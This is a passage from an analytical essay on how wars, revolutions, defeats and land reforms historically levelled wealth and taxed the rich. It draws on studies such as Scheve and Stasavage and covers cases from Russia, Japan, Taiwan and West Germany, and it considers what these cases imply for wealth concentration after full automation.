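T is the top tax rate in country i during five-year period t. D is 1 if all men could vote in the previous period and 0 if not. W records mobilisation for a mass war in the previous period, and X stands for other influences, such as GDP per person or a left-wing government. The constant c(i) accounts for lasting differences between countries, such as a dislike of high taxes, and p(t) accounts for changes common to all countries, such as a worldwide depression. So β₁ and β₂ measure how far a country's tax rate departed from the general pattern after it gave all men the vote or mobilised for a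 mass war.

For income taxes, β₂ is about 17 points. Replacing the country constants with each country's own tax rate in the previous period lowers it to about 15. Both figures are far below 52, partly because many countries that stayed out of the Second World War also raised their rates steeply during it.

Universal male suffrage is estimated to raise the top tax rate by 0.4 points, with a standard error of about 6, so the true effect could plausibly be anything from a fall of 12 points to a rise of 12. Including previous tax rates gives a more precise estimate, slightly below zero. Simpler comparisons also show no sign that suffrage raised top rates. In 1900, countries where all men could vote had a lower average top rate than the others, and British top rates didn't jump after any of the Reform Acts that widened the vote. Hemel regrets that the book leaves out women's suffrage, which other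 researchers have linked to progressive economic policies.

War seemed to raise top tax rates more in countries with competitive elections. Mobilisation raised the top income tax rate by about 24 percentage points in those countries and by about 1 point in the others. When the analysis includes previous tax rates, the estimates are 16 and 11 points, a gap small enough to be chance. Perhaps voters needed both a wartime grievance and a parliament that depended on their support to get higher taxes on the rich.

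High inequality did not lead to high taxes. Scheve and Stasavage found that past inequality doesn't help to predict a country's top tax rate once its past rates are known, though past tax rates do help to predict later inequality. This counts against the hope that extreme inequality after full automation would by itself lead to higher taxes on the rich, although no country on record has had incomes as unequal as Trammell and Patel expect.

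### The compensatory argument

Scheve and Stasavage (2010) had already argued that the usual story, in which elections and workers' parties brought redistribution, leaves out mass warfare. They argue that war led to redistribution by changing what people considered fair. In their account, people want the state to treat citizens as equals but disagree about what this requires. Some think everybody should pay the same rate, while others think the rich should pay a higher rate because they miss the money less. A third view, the compensatory argument, is that the rich should pay more because the state has favoured them or asked more of others. In the nineteenth century people used this argument mainly to defend income tax as a counterweight to other taxes that fell harder on the poor.

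Conscription made the compensatory argument far more persuasive. When a state sends young men to the trenches while shareholders stay at home and collect wartime profits, the unequal treatment is obvious, and the people at home can at least give up money. In 1914 David Lloyd George, Britain's finance minister, predicted that men who couldn't volunteer were "not going to grudge a fair share of their possessions". Scheve and Stasavage classified the main argument of each speech in the British parliament's income tax debates. Among speeches about fairness, the share making the compensatory argument rose from under 6% before the war to 62% during it.

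The sequence in Canada fits too. At first the country fought with volunteers and paid for the war with tariffs, consumption taxes and debt. In April 1917 the finance minister was still rejecting an income tax. The government announced conscription in May, unions and the left demanded the "conscription of wealth", and in July the government introduced an income tax bill.

Taxes on ordinary people also rose during the wars, but by much less. Scheve and Stasavage reproduce estimates of the total tax burden in Britain, as a percentage of income:

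| Annual income | 1913 | 1918 | 1941 |
|---|---|---|---|
| £100 | 5.4% | 9.9% | 19.1% |
| £500 | 4.4% | 10.2% | 18.4% |
| £10,000 | 8.0% | 42.5% | 68.3% |
| £50,000 | 8.4% | 50.6% | 90.7% |

The countries in the worst financial trouble weren't the ones that taxed the rich most heavily, which counts against the explanation that governments needed money and the rich had it. War also doesn't seem to have worked by ruining the rich and so weakening them politically, because Britain and the United States, which lost relatively little property, raised their rates as much as France did. Weak tax offices don't explain why the comparisons show no effect of suffrage, because inheritance taxes take little administrative capacity to collect and the results for them match those for income taxes.

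### Persuasion or bargaining power

Hemel accepts the finding about when governments taxed the rich but doubts the explanation. If young men are risking their lives, fairness would seem to demand more money from everyone who stays at home, not from the rich in particular. The timing also fits the explanation poorly. America's top tax rate stayed above 90% for more than a decade after the Korean War, when many of the people paying it had fought in the Second World War. It then fell to 70% just as the country was sending more troops to Vietnam.

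Inertia could explain part of this. In Scheve and Stasavage's model that includes previous tax rates, about 79% of any rise carries over from one five-year period to the next, so about half of a wartime increase would remain after 15 years. This shows how slowly rates fell but doesn't explain why voters accepted them. Scheve and Stasavage think rates eventually fell because the compensatory argument lost its force in peacetime. They find no link between restrictions on moving capital abroad and top personal tax rates, though researchers commonly find one for company taxes, which would matter more for AI firms.

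Hemel suggests that the poor may have won because they had something the state needed. Mass warfare made able-bodied young men scarce, and the rich could not supply enough of them. Workers and soldiers could therefore demand more in return for their cooperation, and politicians described the resulting deal as fair. The voting and tax data can't distinguish this explanation from Scheve and Stasavage's, because conscription gave the poor both a fairness argument and bargaining power. The difference matters after advanced AI because people whom neither employers nor armies need would have lost that bargaining power. If it was the reason the poor won, good arguments would not replace it, whereas if they won by persuasion, somebody might find a new argument that persuades.

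Dorr and Shin (2020), in *War, inequality, and taxation*, find that war raises taxes on the rich only where elites lack the economic resources to prevent it. They measure these resources by elites' share of national income. Their evidence covers up to 18 countries from the late nineteenth century to the 2010s, and votes on tax bills in the US Senate between 1913 and 2008. They describe war mobilisation as the start of a class conflict in which the poor want the rich to pay in exchange for conscription, while the rich want lower taxes because they expect the war to cost them part of their wealth anyway.

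If this is right, even a mass war might fail to raise taxes on the rich once most income goes to owners of capital. But Britain's experience in the First World War is evidence against a simple version of the claim. In 1914 the top 1% owned around 70% of all wealth, yet within four years the tax burden on the largest incomes had risen sixfold. Elites' resources probably help them resist taxes, but a sufficiently desperate war seems able to overcome a great deal of that resistance.

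### Few wars, and tax rates instead of wealth

Scheve and Stasavage's income tax regressions use about 600 observations, but the evidence is more limited than that number suggests. Most of the variation in mobilisation comes from the two world wars, and the countries in each war were reacting to the same events. The effects of anything else that set the belligerents apart in those years, such as inflation, stronger unions or fear of revolution after 1917, could be mistaken for effects of mobilisation. If some neutral countries raised taxes because the belligerents had, comparing the two groups understates the effect of war.

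A more basic limit is that a top tax rate doesn't measure how much of the wealth the richest people hold. The rate applies only above some threshold, and owners can give property away or hide it. Even a tax that everybody pays may be too small to stop wealth from concentrating. Suppose a family reinvests everything at 5% a year while the country's total wealth grows at 3%. Over thirty years the family's share of that wealth rises by 78%, or by 42% if the state then takes 20% of the estate. At the 30% returns discussed earlier, the tax would make little difference.

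Some direct evidence on wealth comes from the top wealth shares of nine countries, where Scheve and Stasavage find signs that higher inheritance taxes came before falls in wealth inequality, and little sign of the reverse. This suggests that taxes may have helped to level wealth, but it doesn't show how much of the fall they caused. In the German study described earlier, wartime taxes directly explain only a small part of the fall in wealth inequality between 1934 and 1952, and the levies after the war explain more.

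### Railways, missiles and the size of armies

Mass mobilisation was possible for only about a century. *Technology and the Era of the Mass Army* (Onorato, Scheve and Stasavage, 2012) traces its rise and decline to changes in transport and communications. Before railways, armies mostly lived off the surrounding land, which could not feed millions of soldiers. Napoleon's troops moved quickly partly because they would have starved if they had stayed put. Trains could carry men, food and ammunition for armies of millions, and the telegraph let generals command them, so states could mobilise 10% or more of their population.

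To test this, Onorato and colleagues collected the army sizes of thirteen great powers from 1600 to 2000 and looked for sudden changes at three dates, using only years in which a country was at war. After 1859, when armies first relied heavily on railways in combat, wartime forces were on average 2 million men larger, and the share of the population under arms rose by about 2 percentage points from a base of under 2%. After 1970, around the time that effective cruise missiles arrived, the share fell by a similar amount. They found no jump after 1789, although many scholars credit the French Revolution with inventing the mass army. Larger railway networks are also associated with higher mobilisation, and possession of cruise missiles with lower mobilisation.

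The argument is stronger for railways than for cruise missiles. Separate research suggests that, with a few exceptions, governments expecting war took over existing lines instead of laying more track, which makes it less likely that states built railways because they wanted large armies. Onorato and colleagues have no similar evidence for cruise missiles, and great powers have fought few wars since 1970. Still, Soviet planners reached the same conclusion as Onorato and colleagues at the time. From the late 1970s, they feared that precise American weapons would defeat their plan to push a mass army westwards across Europe.

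The railway also changed who had to fight. For most of the nineteenth century, the middle classes and the rich in Europe had many ways to escape conscription, including paying for a replacement. Universal conscription spread only once armies needed enormous numbers of soldiers, and it reached Britain in 1916 and the United States in 1917. Demands to conscript wealth were also loudest in those years.

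### If wars need few soldiers

Autonomous weapons would take this trend further. Few citizens would risk their lives at the front in a war fought mainly by machines, so the version of the compensatory argument that worked best in the twentieth century would barely apply. Hemel's bargaining version leads to the same prediction, because a government that doesn't need soldiers doesn't have to offer concessions in return for their cooperation. On either account, such a war could be long, expensive and destructive without producing the steep taxes on the rich of 1914–1945, though it might still level wealth by destroying property.

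One wartime argument that could survive without conscription is that nobody should get rich from a war. Canada began taxing war profits in 1916, a year before it conscripted anyone, and a government could make the same case against companies that sell it weapons and AI. But the argument covers only particular profits. Scheve and Stasavage find the same limit when they look for compensatory arguments suited to peacetime, since the 2008 bank bailouts might justify taxing Wall Street but not Silicon Valley. A charge of state favouritism towards AI companies would have to rest on favours those companies had received. A tax on excess profits also wouldn't by itself change who owns the companies.

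Two developments since 2020 could test the compensatory argument. During the pandemic, governments relied on nurses and shop workers to take risks while many people worked safely from home, which is the kind of unequal sacrifice the argument is about. European rearmament is closer to the reverse case, since governments have greatly increased military spending without mobilising anywhere near 2% of their populations. If Scheve and Stasavage are right, this should leave top tax rates roughly unchanged.

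### What elections have done without a war

Economists have long had a reason to expect democracy to redistribute even in peacetime. In a standard model, the state taxes everybody's income at the same rate τ and pays the revenue back in equal amounts, but taxation wastes some income. A person with income y, in a country where average income is ȳ, ends up with

(1 − τ)y + τȳ − C(τ)ȳ

where C(τ) is the waste. This person favours a higher rate until the extra waste, C′(τ), reaches 1 − y/ȳ. Anyone with below-average income therefore wants some tax, and the further below average they are, the more they want. Under majority rule the voter in the middle of the income distribution decides, so giving poorer people the vote pushes taxes up.

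In the model, more inequality can lead to less redistribution. *Democracy, Redistribution and Inequality* (Acemoglu, Naidu and colleagues, 2013) gives an example. If a third of the people earn 2, a third earn 3 and a third earn 7, the middle voter earns less than the average of 4 and wants a tax. If the incomes are 0, 4 and 8, inequality is greater, but the middle voter earns exactly the average and wants no tax. Full automation would look more like the first case, with the middle voter much further below the average. A middle voter with a fifth of the average income would support a higher rate until more than 80% of the extra revenue was wasted. The model assumes that governments do what the majority wants, but it doesn't require voters to be useful as workers or soldiers.

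In practice, the effect of democracy is much weaker. Acemoglu and colleagues followed 184 countries from 1960 to 2010 and compared those that became democratic with those that didn't. In the long run, democracy raised tax revenue as a share of GDP by about 16%, which would take a country from 20% of GDP to about 23%. They found no robust effect on inequality. Poor inequality data may partly explain this, but a government can also collect more tax without taking more from the rich or spending the money on the poor.

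Acemoglu and colleagues offer several other reasons why the expected levelling may not happen. A middle class that holds the deciding votes may redistribute to itself, from the poor as well as the rich. Democracy can also open skilled jobs and business to people whom the old regime had kept out, and some of them will do much better than others. Capture is the reason most relevant to AI. Rich people who lose formal power may spend more on informal power, by lobbying, funding parties or controlling local police, or they may threaten to move their capital abroad. Inequality tended to rise after democratisation where land ownership was very unequal, which Acemoglu and colleagues interpret as a sign that landowners had partly captured the new democracies. Their evidence doesn't cover concentrated ownership of AI, but AI's owners would have the same incentive and far more money to spend.

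### Why autocrats have redistributed more land

Taxes mostly take from the yearly flow of income. According to *On the Political Economy of Land Reform* (2022), democratic policies typically leave the distribution of wealth "more or less intact" because opponents can block the redistribution of wealth more easily. Land reform is the main peacetime exception, and autocracies have done more of it. In *Democracy and the Threat of Redistribution in Latin America*, Albertus counted roughly 140 million hectares of private land that governments expropriated in 19 Latin American countries between 1951 and 1990, about two and a half times the area of France. Redistribution was greatest under military rule. *Political regimes and redistribution* (Albertus 2011) reports a similar pattern after adding expropriations of banks and natural resources.

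Albertus argues that land redistribution requires two conditions, and tests this in *A Cross-National Analysis of Land Reform in Latin America* (2015). First, the people in power must draw their support from groups other than the landowners, so that they can expropriate land without splitting their own coalition. Second, there must be few institutions that can stop them. In a democracy with many checks, a legislature can withhold funding, landowners can capture the bureaucracy, or a court can strike down the law. A dictator with a loyal army faces fewer obstacles and benefits from expropriation, which ruins potential rivals and can win support among the poor. Dictators who expropriated tended to stay in office longer. Democracies have also redistributed land, mainly where a revolution or similar upheaval had left the old elite weak when democracy began.

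Still, autocracy doesn't reliably level wealth. Latin American militaries often protected landowners, and Albertus argues that the rich sometimes backed democracy because they couldn't predict what a military government would do to them. *Why autocrats redistribute income and wealth*, published in The Loop, reports that strong ruling parties are linked to redistribution in only some kinds of autocracy. Confiscated land doesn't always go to the poor either. In a theoretical model by Rob Davies and others, an autocrat divides it between elite supporters, to keep them loyal, and the people who farm it, to calm them. The more unequal land ownership is at the start, the more likely this division is to increase the inequality.

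Albertus's conditions suggest that expropriation after advanced AI would depend partly on whom the government relies on. A ruler who relied on AI companies for money, administration or weapons would have little reason to expropriate their owners, even if no court or parliament could prevent it. A ruler who controlled the weapons independently and saw the owners as rivals might well expropriate them, but could then keep the companies instead of sharing them out.

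## Case histories of levelling after defeat and revolution

The statistics link heavy taxes on the rich to mass warfare, but they show little about how a government takes property from people who want to keep it. The seven cases below, in which levelling followed a revolution, a military defeat or the end of colonial rule, give that detail. The cases differ in who held armed force, what the asset was, whether the owners were paid, how far ownership evened out and whether the change lasted.

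| Case | Who held armed force | Main assets | What the owners received |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russia after 1917 | Red Army | Land, banks, factories | Nothing |
| China from the late 1940s | Communist army | Farmland, later firms | Nothing for land, ten years of interest for firms |
| Japan, 1945–50 | American-led occupation | Farmland, shares, personal wealth | Payments for land and shares, nothing for the levy |
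| South Korea, 1948–50s | US army, then the new republic | Farmland | Bonds worth one and a half harvests |
| Taiwan, 1949–53 | Nationalist army from the mainland | Farmland | Bonds and shares worth two and a half harvests |
| West Germany from 1952 | Western Allies | Nearly all net wealth | Nothing, but up to 30 years to pay |
| US South, 1865 | Union army | Enslaved people | Nothing |

### Confiscation in Russia and China

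The Bolsheviks took over Russia's land, banks and large factories within about a year of seizing power in 1917. Hardly any private fortunes were left to measure, so Novokmet, Piketty and Zucman (2017) track incomes instead in *From Soviets to Oligarchs*. They estimate that the richest tenth's share of all income fell from 45–50% in 1905 to 20–25% under Soviet rule, and the top 1%'s share from a little under 20% to 4–5%. The 1905 figure is shaky because it is based on the incomes tsarist officials expected to tax, and the Soviet figures leave out the elite's access to special shops and holiday homes. But the fall is too large to be explained by either problem.

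The Russian civil war killed between 7 and 12 million people, most of them civilians who died of hunger or disease. When the state forced peasants into collective farms around 1930, it deported about two million people as supposed rich peasants, and the famine that followed killed at least five million.

In China, Communist officials sorted villagers into classes, had them denounce their landlords in public, and gave more than 40% of the country's farmland to some 300 million peasants. Estimates of the campaign's death toll run from under a million to several million. The state then merged the peasants' plots into collectives during the 1950s. The famine of 1959–61, which followed further forced collectivisation, killed between 15 and 45 million people. The state took over private firms in 1956 and paid the former owners 5% interest a year until the Cultural Revolution.

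In both countries private wealth became more equal mainly because there was so little of it. Control over capital became more concentrated, in the hands of party officials.

State ownership also made the levelling easy to reverse, since one owner could give everything away at once. Novokmet and colleagues estimate that in 1990 Russia's public wealth was worth about 300% of national income and its private wealth little more than 100%. By 2015 public wealth was below 100% and private wealth above 350%. Most of the fall in public wealth took place between 1991 and 1995. Seventy years of income levelling were undone over about the same years, as the top tenth's share of income rose from under 25% to over 45%.

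The Russian government issued every citizen a voucher that could buy shares in state companies, a policy close to universal basic capital. But prices rose nearly 5,000-fold between 1990 and 1996, which destroyed people's savings. Few people knew what a voucher was worth, and small groups bought them up cheaply. In the loans-for-shares deals of 1995, the government borrowed from banks against its stakes in oil and metal companies and never repaid the loans, so insiders got the stakes at low prices. Tenants, by contrast, could claim their flats free of charge and had years to decide, and private housing grew from less than 50% of national income to about 200%. Many kept their flats, probably in part because a flat is useful to a poor family in a way that a share certificate isn't.

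Much of the new wealth then left Russia. Novokmet and colleagues estimate that Russians' offshore holdings in 2015 were about 85% of national income, roughly equal to all household financial assets inside the country. Norway also earned large trade surpluses from oil and gas, but put the money into a public wealth fund.

China privatised more slowly than Russia, and by 2015 public authorities still controlled most of its corporations. Its top income shares rose much less than Russia's. The same was true of the Czech Republic, Hungary and Poland, where the top 1% received 10–14% of income, compared with 20–25% in Russia. Novokmet and colleagues suspect that Russia's rapid privatisation explains part of the gap, though they expect unequal wages also contributed. They have little direct evidence on Russian wealth beyond the Forbes list of billionaires.

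### Japan's losses before and after the surrender

Moriguchi and Saez (2010), in *The Evolution of Income Concentration in Japan, 1886–2005*, find that the levelling of incomes in Japan was complete before the American occupation began, though people often credit the occupation with making the country equal. The top 1%'s share of income fell by 68% between 1938 and 1945.

Japan's own military government did most of the levelling, to obtain resources for the war. It capped dividends at 8% of a company's equity in 1940 and at 5% by 1945, limited executives' bonuses, froze rents and paid tenant farmers more for rice than it paid their landlords. It also raised income taxes six times in eight years. Inflation reduced the value of bonds and deposits. American bombing came too late to explain levelling that had begun in 1938, but by the end the war had destroyed a quarter of the country's physical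 assets. It killed about three million Japanese, and Japanese forces killed many millions of people elsewhere in Asia.

The occupation mattered more for wealth. It held all the armed force and had its own reason to act, since many Americans thought landlords and big-business families had supported Japanese militarism. According to the National Diet Library's *Economic Reconstruction*, the occupation's November 1945 order to tax war profits was meant to control inflation and demilitarise the economy. Three larger measures followed.

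The harshest measure in occupied Japan was a capital levy. According to a University of Pittsburgh account of the occupation, the Japanese parliament passed it in November 1946 under strong American pressure. It taxed all personal assets above 100,000 yen (about 300 dollars), at rates that started at 25% and reached 90% for assets of 15 million yen or more. Moriguchi and Saez report that about 13% of households paid the tax and lost a third of their property on average. The richest 5,000 households lost more than 70%.

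The land reform of 1947–50 forced landlords to sell land to their tenants. Landlords received compensation, but inflation reduced it to a small fraction of the land's value. Tenants farmed 46% of the land in 1941 and 9% in 1955.

The occupation also broke up the zaibatsu, family-controlled conglomerates such as Mitsui and Mitsubishi that were run through holding companies. It removed their directors and sold their shares to employees and other investors. This was the best known of the three measures but the mildest for the families, whose wealth was confiscated mainly through the levy. According to a second University of Pittsburgh history, they persuaded the occupation to pay them in cash instead of bonds they couldn't sell, and some seem to have bought back shares and regained control after 1952. The zaibatsu families were also only a small part of the elite. Among the 5,000 people with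 the highest incomes in 1936, 3% had ties to a zaibatsu holding company.

Moriguchi and Saez estimate from estate tax records that the average estate in the top 0.01% shrank by a factor of 140 between 1936 and 1949, after adjusting for inflation. Estates in the lower half of the top 1% shrank by a factor of 18. The levy can't account for most of the fall at the very top. A 70% tax divides a fortune by about three, so inflation, bombing, land reform and the collapse of share values would have to account for a further factor of about 40. The records for these years are imprecise, and the 1936 and 1949 figures cover different people, so the factor of 140 gives only an order of magnitude.

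The levelling in Japan lasted. In 2005 the largest estates were still smaller than in 1936, although income per person had grown tenfold. Moriguchi and Saez attribute this partly to permanent taxes. The top income tax rate stayed at 60–75% until the late 1980s, and the top rate on estates went above 70%. The inheritance tax still reaches 55%, according to 360info. A 1947 law also required families to divide estates instead of leaving everything to the eldest son. Companies also came to own each other's shares and paid low dividends, so owning shares no longer brought in much income. The rich did not pull away again during these decades of fast growth, which is some evidence against the idea that levelling must reverse once an economy booms.

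### Land reform in South Korea and Taiwan

Japan had ruled both Korea and Taiwan as colonies, and after its defeat, Japanese owners could no longer claim the large amounts of farmland they held there. Governments in both places sold that land to tenants, then redistributed land owned by local landlords.

In South Korea, the American military government sold formerly Japanese-owned land in 1948. The new republic's law, which took effect in 1950, limited farms to about three hectares and set compensation for land above that limit at one and a half times its yearly harvest. A landlord who had been collecting half of the crop received about three years' rent. The government paid in bonds over five years, and wartime inflation wiped out most of their value. Many landlords had anticipated the reform and sold to their tenants privately, often for little. The share of farmland under tenancy fell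 from about 65% in 1945 to 8% in 1951.

North Korea had confiscated its landlords' estates in 1946, so the South Korean government had a strong reason to offer farmers something comparable. The Korean War broke out as the South's land reform began and killed between two and three million people.

Taiwan's landlords had no ties to the army that controlled the island. The Chinese Nationalists had moved their government there after losing the mainland to the Communists, and few of their officials owned farmland on the island. Landlords also had reason to fear opposing them, because Nationalist troops had killed between 18,000 and 28,000 people after an uprising in 1947, by a later government estimate, including many from the local elite. The government first capped rents at 37.5% of the main crop. In 1953 it bought land above about three hectares for two and a half times the annual main crop,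 equal to nearly seven years of the capped rent. It paid 70% of the price in bonds whose value followed crop prices, which protected landlords from inflation, and 30% in shares of state companies.

Both reforms lasted, because millions of new owners had a reason to defend them and legal limits on farm size kept anyone from rebuilding a large estate. But they levelled land when it was losing importance, and did little to stop industrial wealth from concentrating. Many Taiwanese landlords sold their company shares cheaply, and a few families who kept or bought them became industrialists. In South Korea the government sold former Japanese factories to well-connected buyers, and some of these firms grew into the family conglomerates that now dominate the economy.

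### West Germany's levy on half of all wealth

West Germany's Equalisation of Burdens Act of 1952 imposed a levy of 50% on a person's net wealth on the day of the currency reform in June 1948. It was nominally one of the heaviest capital levies an elected parliament has ever passed, but most owners paid it out of income and kept their property.

The war that Germany began killed tens of millions of people, including six million Jews whom the Nazi regime murdered. After the defeat, about eight million Germans who had fled or been driven out of eastern Europe reached West Germany by 1950, usually with almost nothing. Hundreds of thousands or more had died on the way. Bombing had ruined some families in the west but not their neighbours. The currency reform then converted most savings at a rate of ten or more old marks to one new mark, while people who owned houses, farms and factories kept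 them.

The argument for compensation was unusually strong because everybody could see that luck had decided who lost. Hughes (1991) writes that the overwhelming majority of Germans favoured levies of 50% or more on the real assets that had survived. Fear also played a part, since millions of people who had lost everything might turn to radical politics. *Equalization of Burdens Means Equalization of Wealth* (1948), a commentary in German History in Documents and Images, warned that blocking the measure would lead to despair and communism.

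Bach (2020), in *DIE LINKE Capital Levy*, describes the levy's terms. For modest fortunes, the first 5,000 marks were exempt, at a time when the average insured worker earned 3,852 marks a year. Owners could deduct war damage. They paid in quarterly instalments until 1979, but anyone who emigrated had to pay all the remaining instalments at once.

Half of a fortune spread over 30 years without interest would be 1.7% of it a year. The levy did carry interest, at rates that depended on the type of property. For a debt D repaid in equal yearly instalments over n years at interest rate r, each instalment is

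D × r / (1 − (1 + r)^(−n))

At an illustrative interest rate of 4% over 30 years, the annual payment comes to 5.8% of the debt, or 2.9% of the original wealth. This is close to what owners were already paying under a temporary levy introduced in 1949. *Zwei deutsche Lastenausgleiche* (Hauser, 2011) reports that the levy charged 3% a year on most property and 2% on rented housing and small farms.

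A charge of 2.9% is far from trivial, because it takes more than half the income from an asset that earns 5%. But the instalments stayed fixed in marks while everything else grew. Hauser gives one measure of this, a rise in building costs of 4.85% a year between 1950 and 1990. The whole economy, measured in current prices, grew by about 9% a year between 1952 and 1979, and more than half of that was real growth. The instalment as a percentage of the property's current value would then have changed as follows:

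| Years since the start | Value unchanged | Value rises 4.85% a year | Value rises 9% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.9% | 2.9% | 2.9% |
| 10 | 2.9% | 1.8% | 1.2% |
| 20 | 2.9% | 1.1% | 0.5% |
| 30 | 2.9% | 0.7% | 0.2% |

An owner who could earn 9% a year on investments would have needed to set aside only about 30% of the original fortune to cover every instalment. The true burden on land and buildings was lower still, because the tax offices used valuations from 1935. If a farm was worth a third more than its official value, the 50% levy came to 37.5% of its actual value. Germany's federal tax court held in a 1963 ruling, reproduced by the legal publisher Haufe, that the law didn't require anybody to hand over half of their wealth, because owners could normally pay from the returns.

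The levy raised 42 billion marks in all. Bach equates this with 60% of GDP in 1952, but he seems to have compared marks with euros. GDP that year was about 137 billion marks, or 70 billion euros, and 42 billion is 60% of 70 billion. With both figures in marks, the share is about 31%, which is still very large. Yearly receipts averaged 1% of 1952 GDP, but by 1979 they were only 0.1% of that year's GDP.

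France imposed a similar levy in 1945 but gave owners much less time to pay. The levy created tax debts worth about 12% of national income, according to *Taxing Wealth and Enrichment* (2026), but the payments amounted to only 3.2%, because owners paid mainly between 1946 and 1948, when prices were rising by about 50% a year. At that rate, an instalment due in two years loses more than half its value. West Germany could spread payments over 30 years because the new mark held its value fairly well. An earlier German levy, in 1919, had failed largely because inflation destroyed the value of the instalments. A government could protect a levy from inflation by linking the instalments to prices or to the value of the asset. After full automation, when capital might grow at 30% a year, a levy fixed in money would become negligible relative to that capital within a decade.

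The money went to people who had lost property, with higher rates of compensation for smaller losses. Under the 1961 rules, a family received full compensation for a loss of up to 4,800 old marks, 40% for a loss of 50,000 and 6.5% for a loss above a million. Yet Hauser concludes that the programme probably restored much of the pre-war ranking of rich and poor, since those who had owned more still got more back. The levies also covered only about two fifths of the fund's spending, and the rest came from general taxation, which the recipients helped to pay.

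So the levy shifted a lot of money without taking many factories or houses from their owners. In the study of German wealth described earlier, post-war levies were the largest single cause of the lasting fall in the top 1%'s share between 1934 and 1952, but they explain less than a third of it.

### Emancipation without compensation

In 1860 the law of the American South treated nearly four million people as property, and their owners valued them at three billion dollars or more, a large part of all southern wealth. The Civil War killed around 700,000 soldiers. The Union's victory freed the enslaved people, and the Fourteenth Amendment then barred any compensation to their former owners.

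Emancipation in the United States differs from the other cases because the assets were people. It ended a monstrous crime, and wealth statistics can barely describe it. Land or shares pass to somebody else when the state takes them, whereas emancipation gave the enslaved possession of themselves and almost nothing else. In early 1865 a Union general set aside coastal land for freed families in plots of up to 40 acres, but President Andrew Johnson returned most of it to the old owners within a year. Most freed people went on to work the same land as sharecroppers or labourers.

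American slaveholders received no compensation because they had fought a war over slavery and lost it. Elsewhere, slaveholders or lords had usually received some. Britain paid its slaveholders 20 million pounds in the 1830s. Novokmet and colleagues recount that after Russia abolished serfdom in 1861, the former serfs themselves had to compensate their landlords, in yearly payments that were supposed to run for 49 years.

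In *The Intergenerational Effects of a Large Wealth Shock* (2021), Philipp Ager, Leah Boustan and Katherine Eriksson traced white southern families through the census. They compared households that had been equally rich in 1860 but held different proportions of their wealth in slaves. Those with more slaves had lost far more by 1870. Yet their sons had almost entirely caught up with the sons of the other households by 1900, and their grandsons had fully caught up by 1940. The later censuses didn't record total wealth, so these findings rest on indirect measures such as occupation. The study also compares rich white families with each other, so it can't show whether southern wealth as a whole became as concentrated as before.

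### How old elites came back

Ager, Boustan and Eriksson think that marriage and connections to other prominent families helped the slaveholders' sons most. Inherited business skill seems to have mattered less. This explanation is plausible because the planters kept most of their land and regained control of politics and the courts once federal troops left in 1877.

The descendants of China's old elite had none of these advantages, and they recovered too. In *Persistence Despite Revolutions*, Alesina, Seror and colleagues (2020) combined old local records with modern censuses and surveys. The Communist and Cultural Revolutions made the population much more equal for a time, but people whose grandparents belonged to the pre-revolution elite now earn 16% more than others and have over 11% more years of schooling. Alesina and colleagues find that families passed on knowledge, skills and values,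 and that networks of relatives survived. NBER's *Riches to Rags and Back Again* describes one descendant, Huang, who collected rubbish as a child to survive, won a university place and founded an electronics retailer that made him one of China's richest men.

These findings are compatible with successful levelling, which means a smaller gap between the top and the rest, regardless of who is at the top. A 16% income advantage is far smaller than the gap between a landlord and a tenant in 1940. A society can remain fairly equal while the grandchildren of its old elite do a little better than average. It can also become very unequal under an entirely new elite, as Russia did.

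Chinese families regained their position through skills and schooling because employers paid for skilled, educated workers. Recovering this way would also be harder after full automation. If machines did all the work, a family that lost its capital would have few ways to earn it back, though connections to whoever controlled the machines might still be worth a great deal.

Old owners can also get their property back directly. After German reunification in 1990, the government returned land, houses and firms in the former East Germany to the people the communist state had taken them from. Hauser points out that these owners got everything back, including any rise in value since, without the 1952 law's limits on large claims. Families already compensated under the earlier programme could take the property instead and repay the compensation without interest. East Germany had held the property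 for up to forty years, but when the state disappeared the previous owners still had documents, and the legislature was sympathetic to them.

### Conditions the cases share

In all seven cases the owners could no longer call on soldiers or police to protect them. The Confederate and Japanese armies had surrendered, the Russian army had collapsed, and Taiwan's landlords had never had an army of their own. West German owners faced no violence, but the Allies controlled the country's security and the law needed their approval. When the new arrangement lost its armed protection, as in the American South in 1877, the old owners recovered much of their power.

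The main assets also couldn't leave the country. Farmland can't be moved, and factories are nearly as immobile. For financial wealth, governments relied on exchange controls and on rules like West Germany's, which made emigrants pay what they owed at once. A state can also use such powers to rob a minority. Germany introduced a 25% tax on the assets of rich emigrants in 1931, and the Nazis used it against Jews fleeing for their lives. In 1938 they added a 25% levy on Jewish property, which Bach calculates brought in 1% of GDP in 1939.

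In each case, those with the power to level wealth also stood to gain from it. The Bolsheviks wanted the factories, the American occupiers wanted to disarm Japan, and the governments in Seoul and Taipei wanted to keep farmers loyal in a contest with communism. Albertus found a similar pattern in Latin America, where rulers took land when they didn't depend on landowners. Self-interest also explains why reforms stopped. According to the University of Pittsburgh account, American businessmen and politicians were shocked to learn in 1947 what the occupation was doing to Japanese fortunes. The occupation later abandoned its zaibatsu programme.

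In Russia in the 1990s, as in 1917, the state had collapsed and no old guard could defend its control over the country's industry. But people could move money abroad, and insiders were best placed to gain, so ownership became far more concentrated. The fall of an old order therefore makes possible a large change in ownership, which can concentrate wealth as well as level it.

Another advantage of land reform was that tenants already knew how to run the farms, so output didn't depend on the landlords staying. Data centres are about as hard to move as rice fields, but an AI company would be harder to take over if its value lay in a few thousand engineers who could resign and move abroad, or in software that somebody could copy to another country. However, AI that could run the company by itself would make a new owner less dependent on the old one.

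### The trouble with choosing cases by their outcome

All seven cases were chosen because levelling happened, or at least because somebody took a great deal of property, so it is hard to know whether the features they share caused these outcomes. Finding out would also require looking at defeats and revolutions after which the rich kept their wealth.

The Philippines became independent in 1946 after years of war and Japanese occupation, with tenant farmers in armed revolt and the United States as its patron, much like South Korea. But its landowners kept control of the legislature, and land reform made little progress for decades. This fits the idea that levelling requires owners to lose political power. With only one comparison, though, reform could equally have stalled because the Philippines, unlike South Korea, had no communist state across its border.

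The seven cases are also not really independent. The United States backed the reforms in Japan, South Korea and Taiwan and influenced West Germany's. All four came within eight years, amid the same fear of communism, and may amount to a single event. The available measures differ too, from income shares in Russia to tenancy in Korea, so nobody can rank the cases by how much they levelled wealth.

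Japan might have had much of its income levelling without the occupation. Moriguchi and Saez note that top income shares also fell during the Second World War in Britain, the United States and Canada, which were not occupied, and fell much less in neutral Sweden and Switzerland. But it is harder to believe that a Japanese parliament would have passed a 90% levy on its own.

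## Case histories of levelling by law in peacetime

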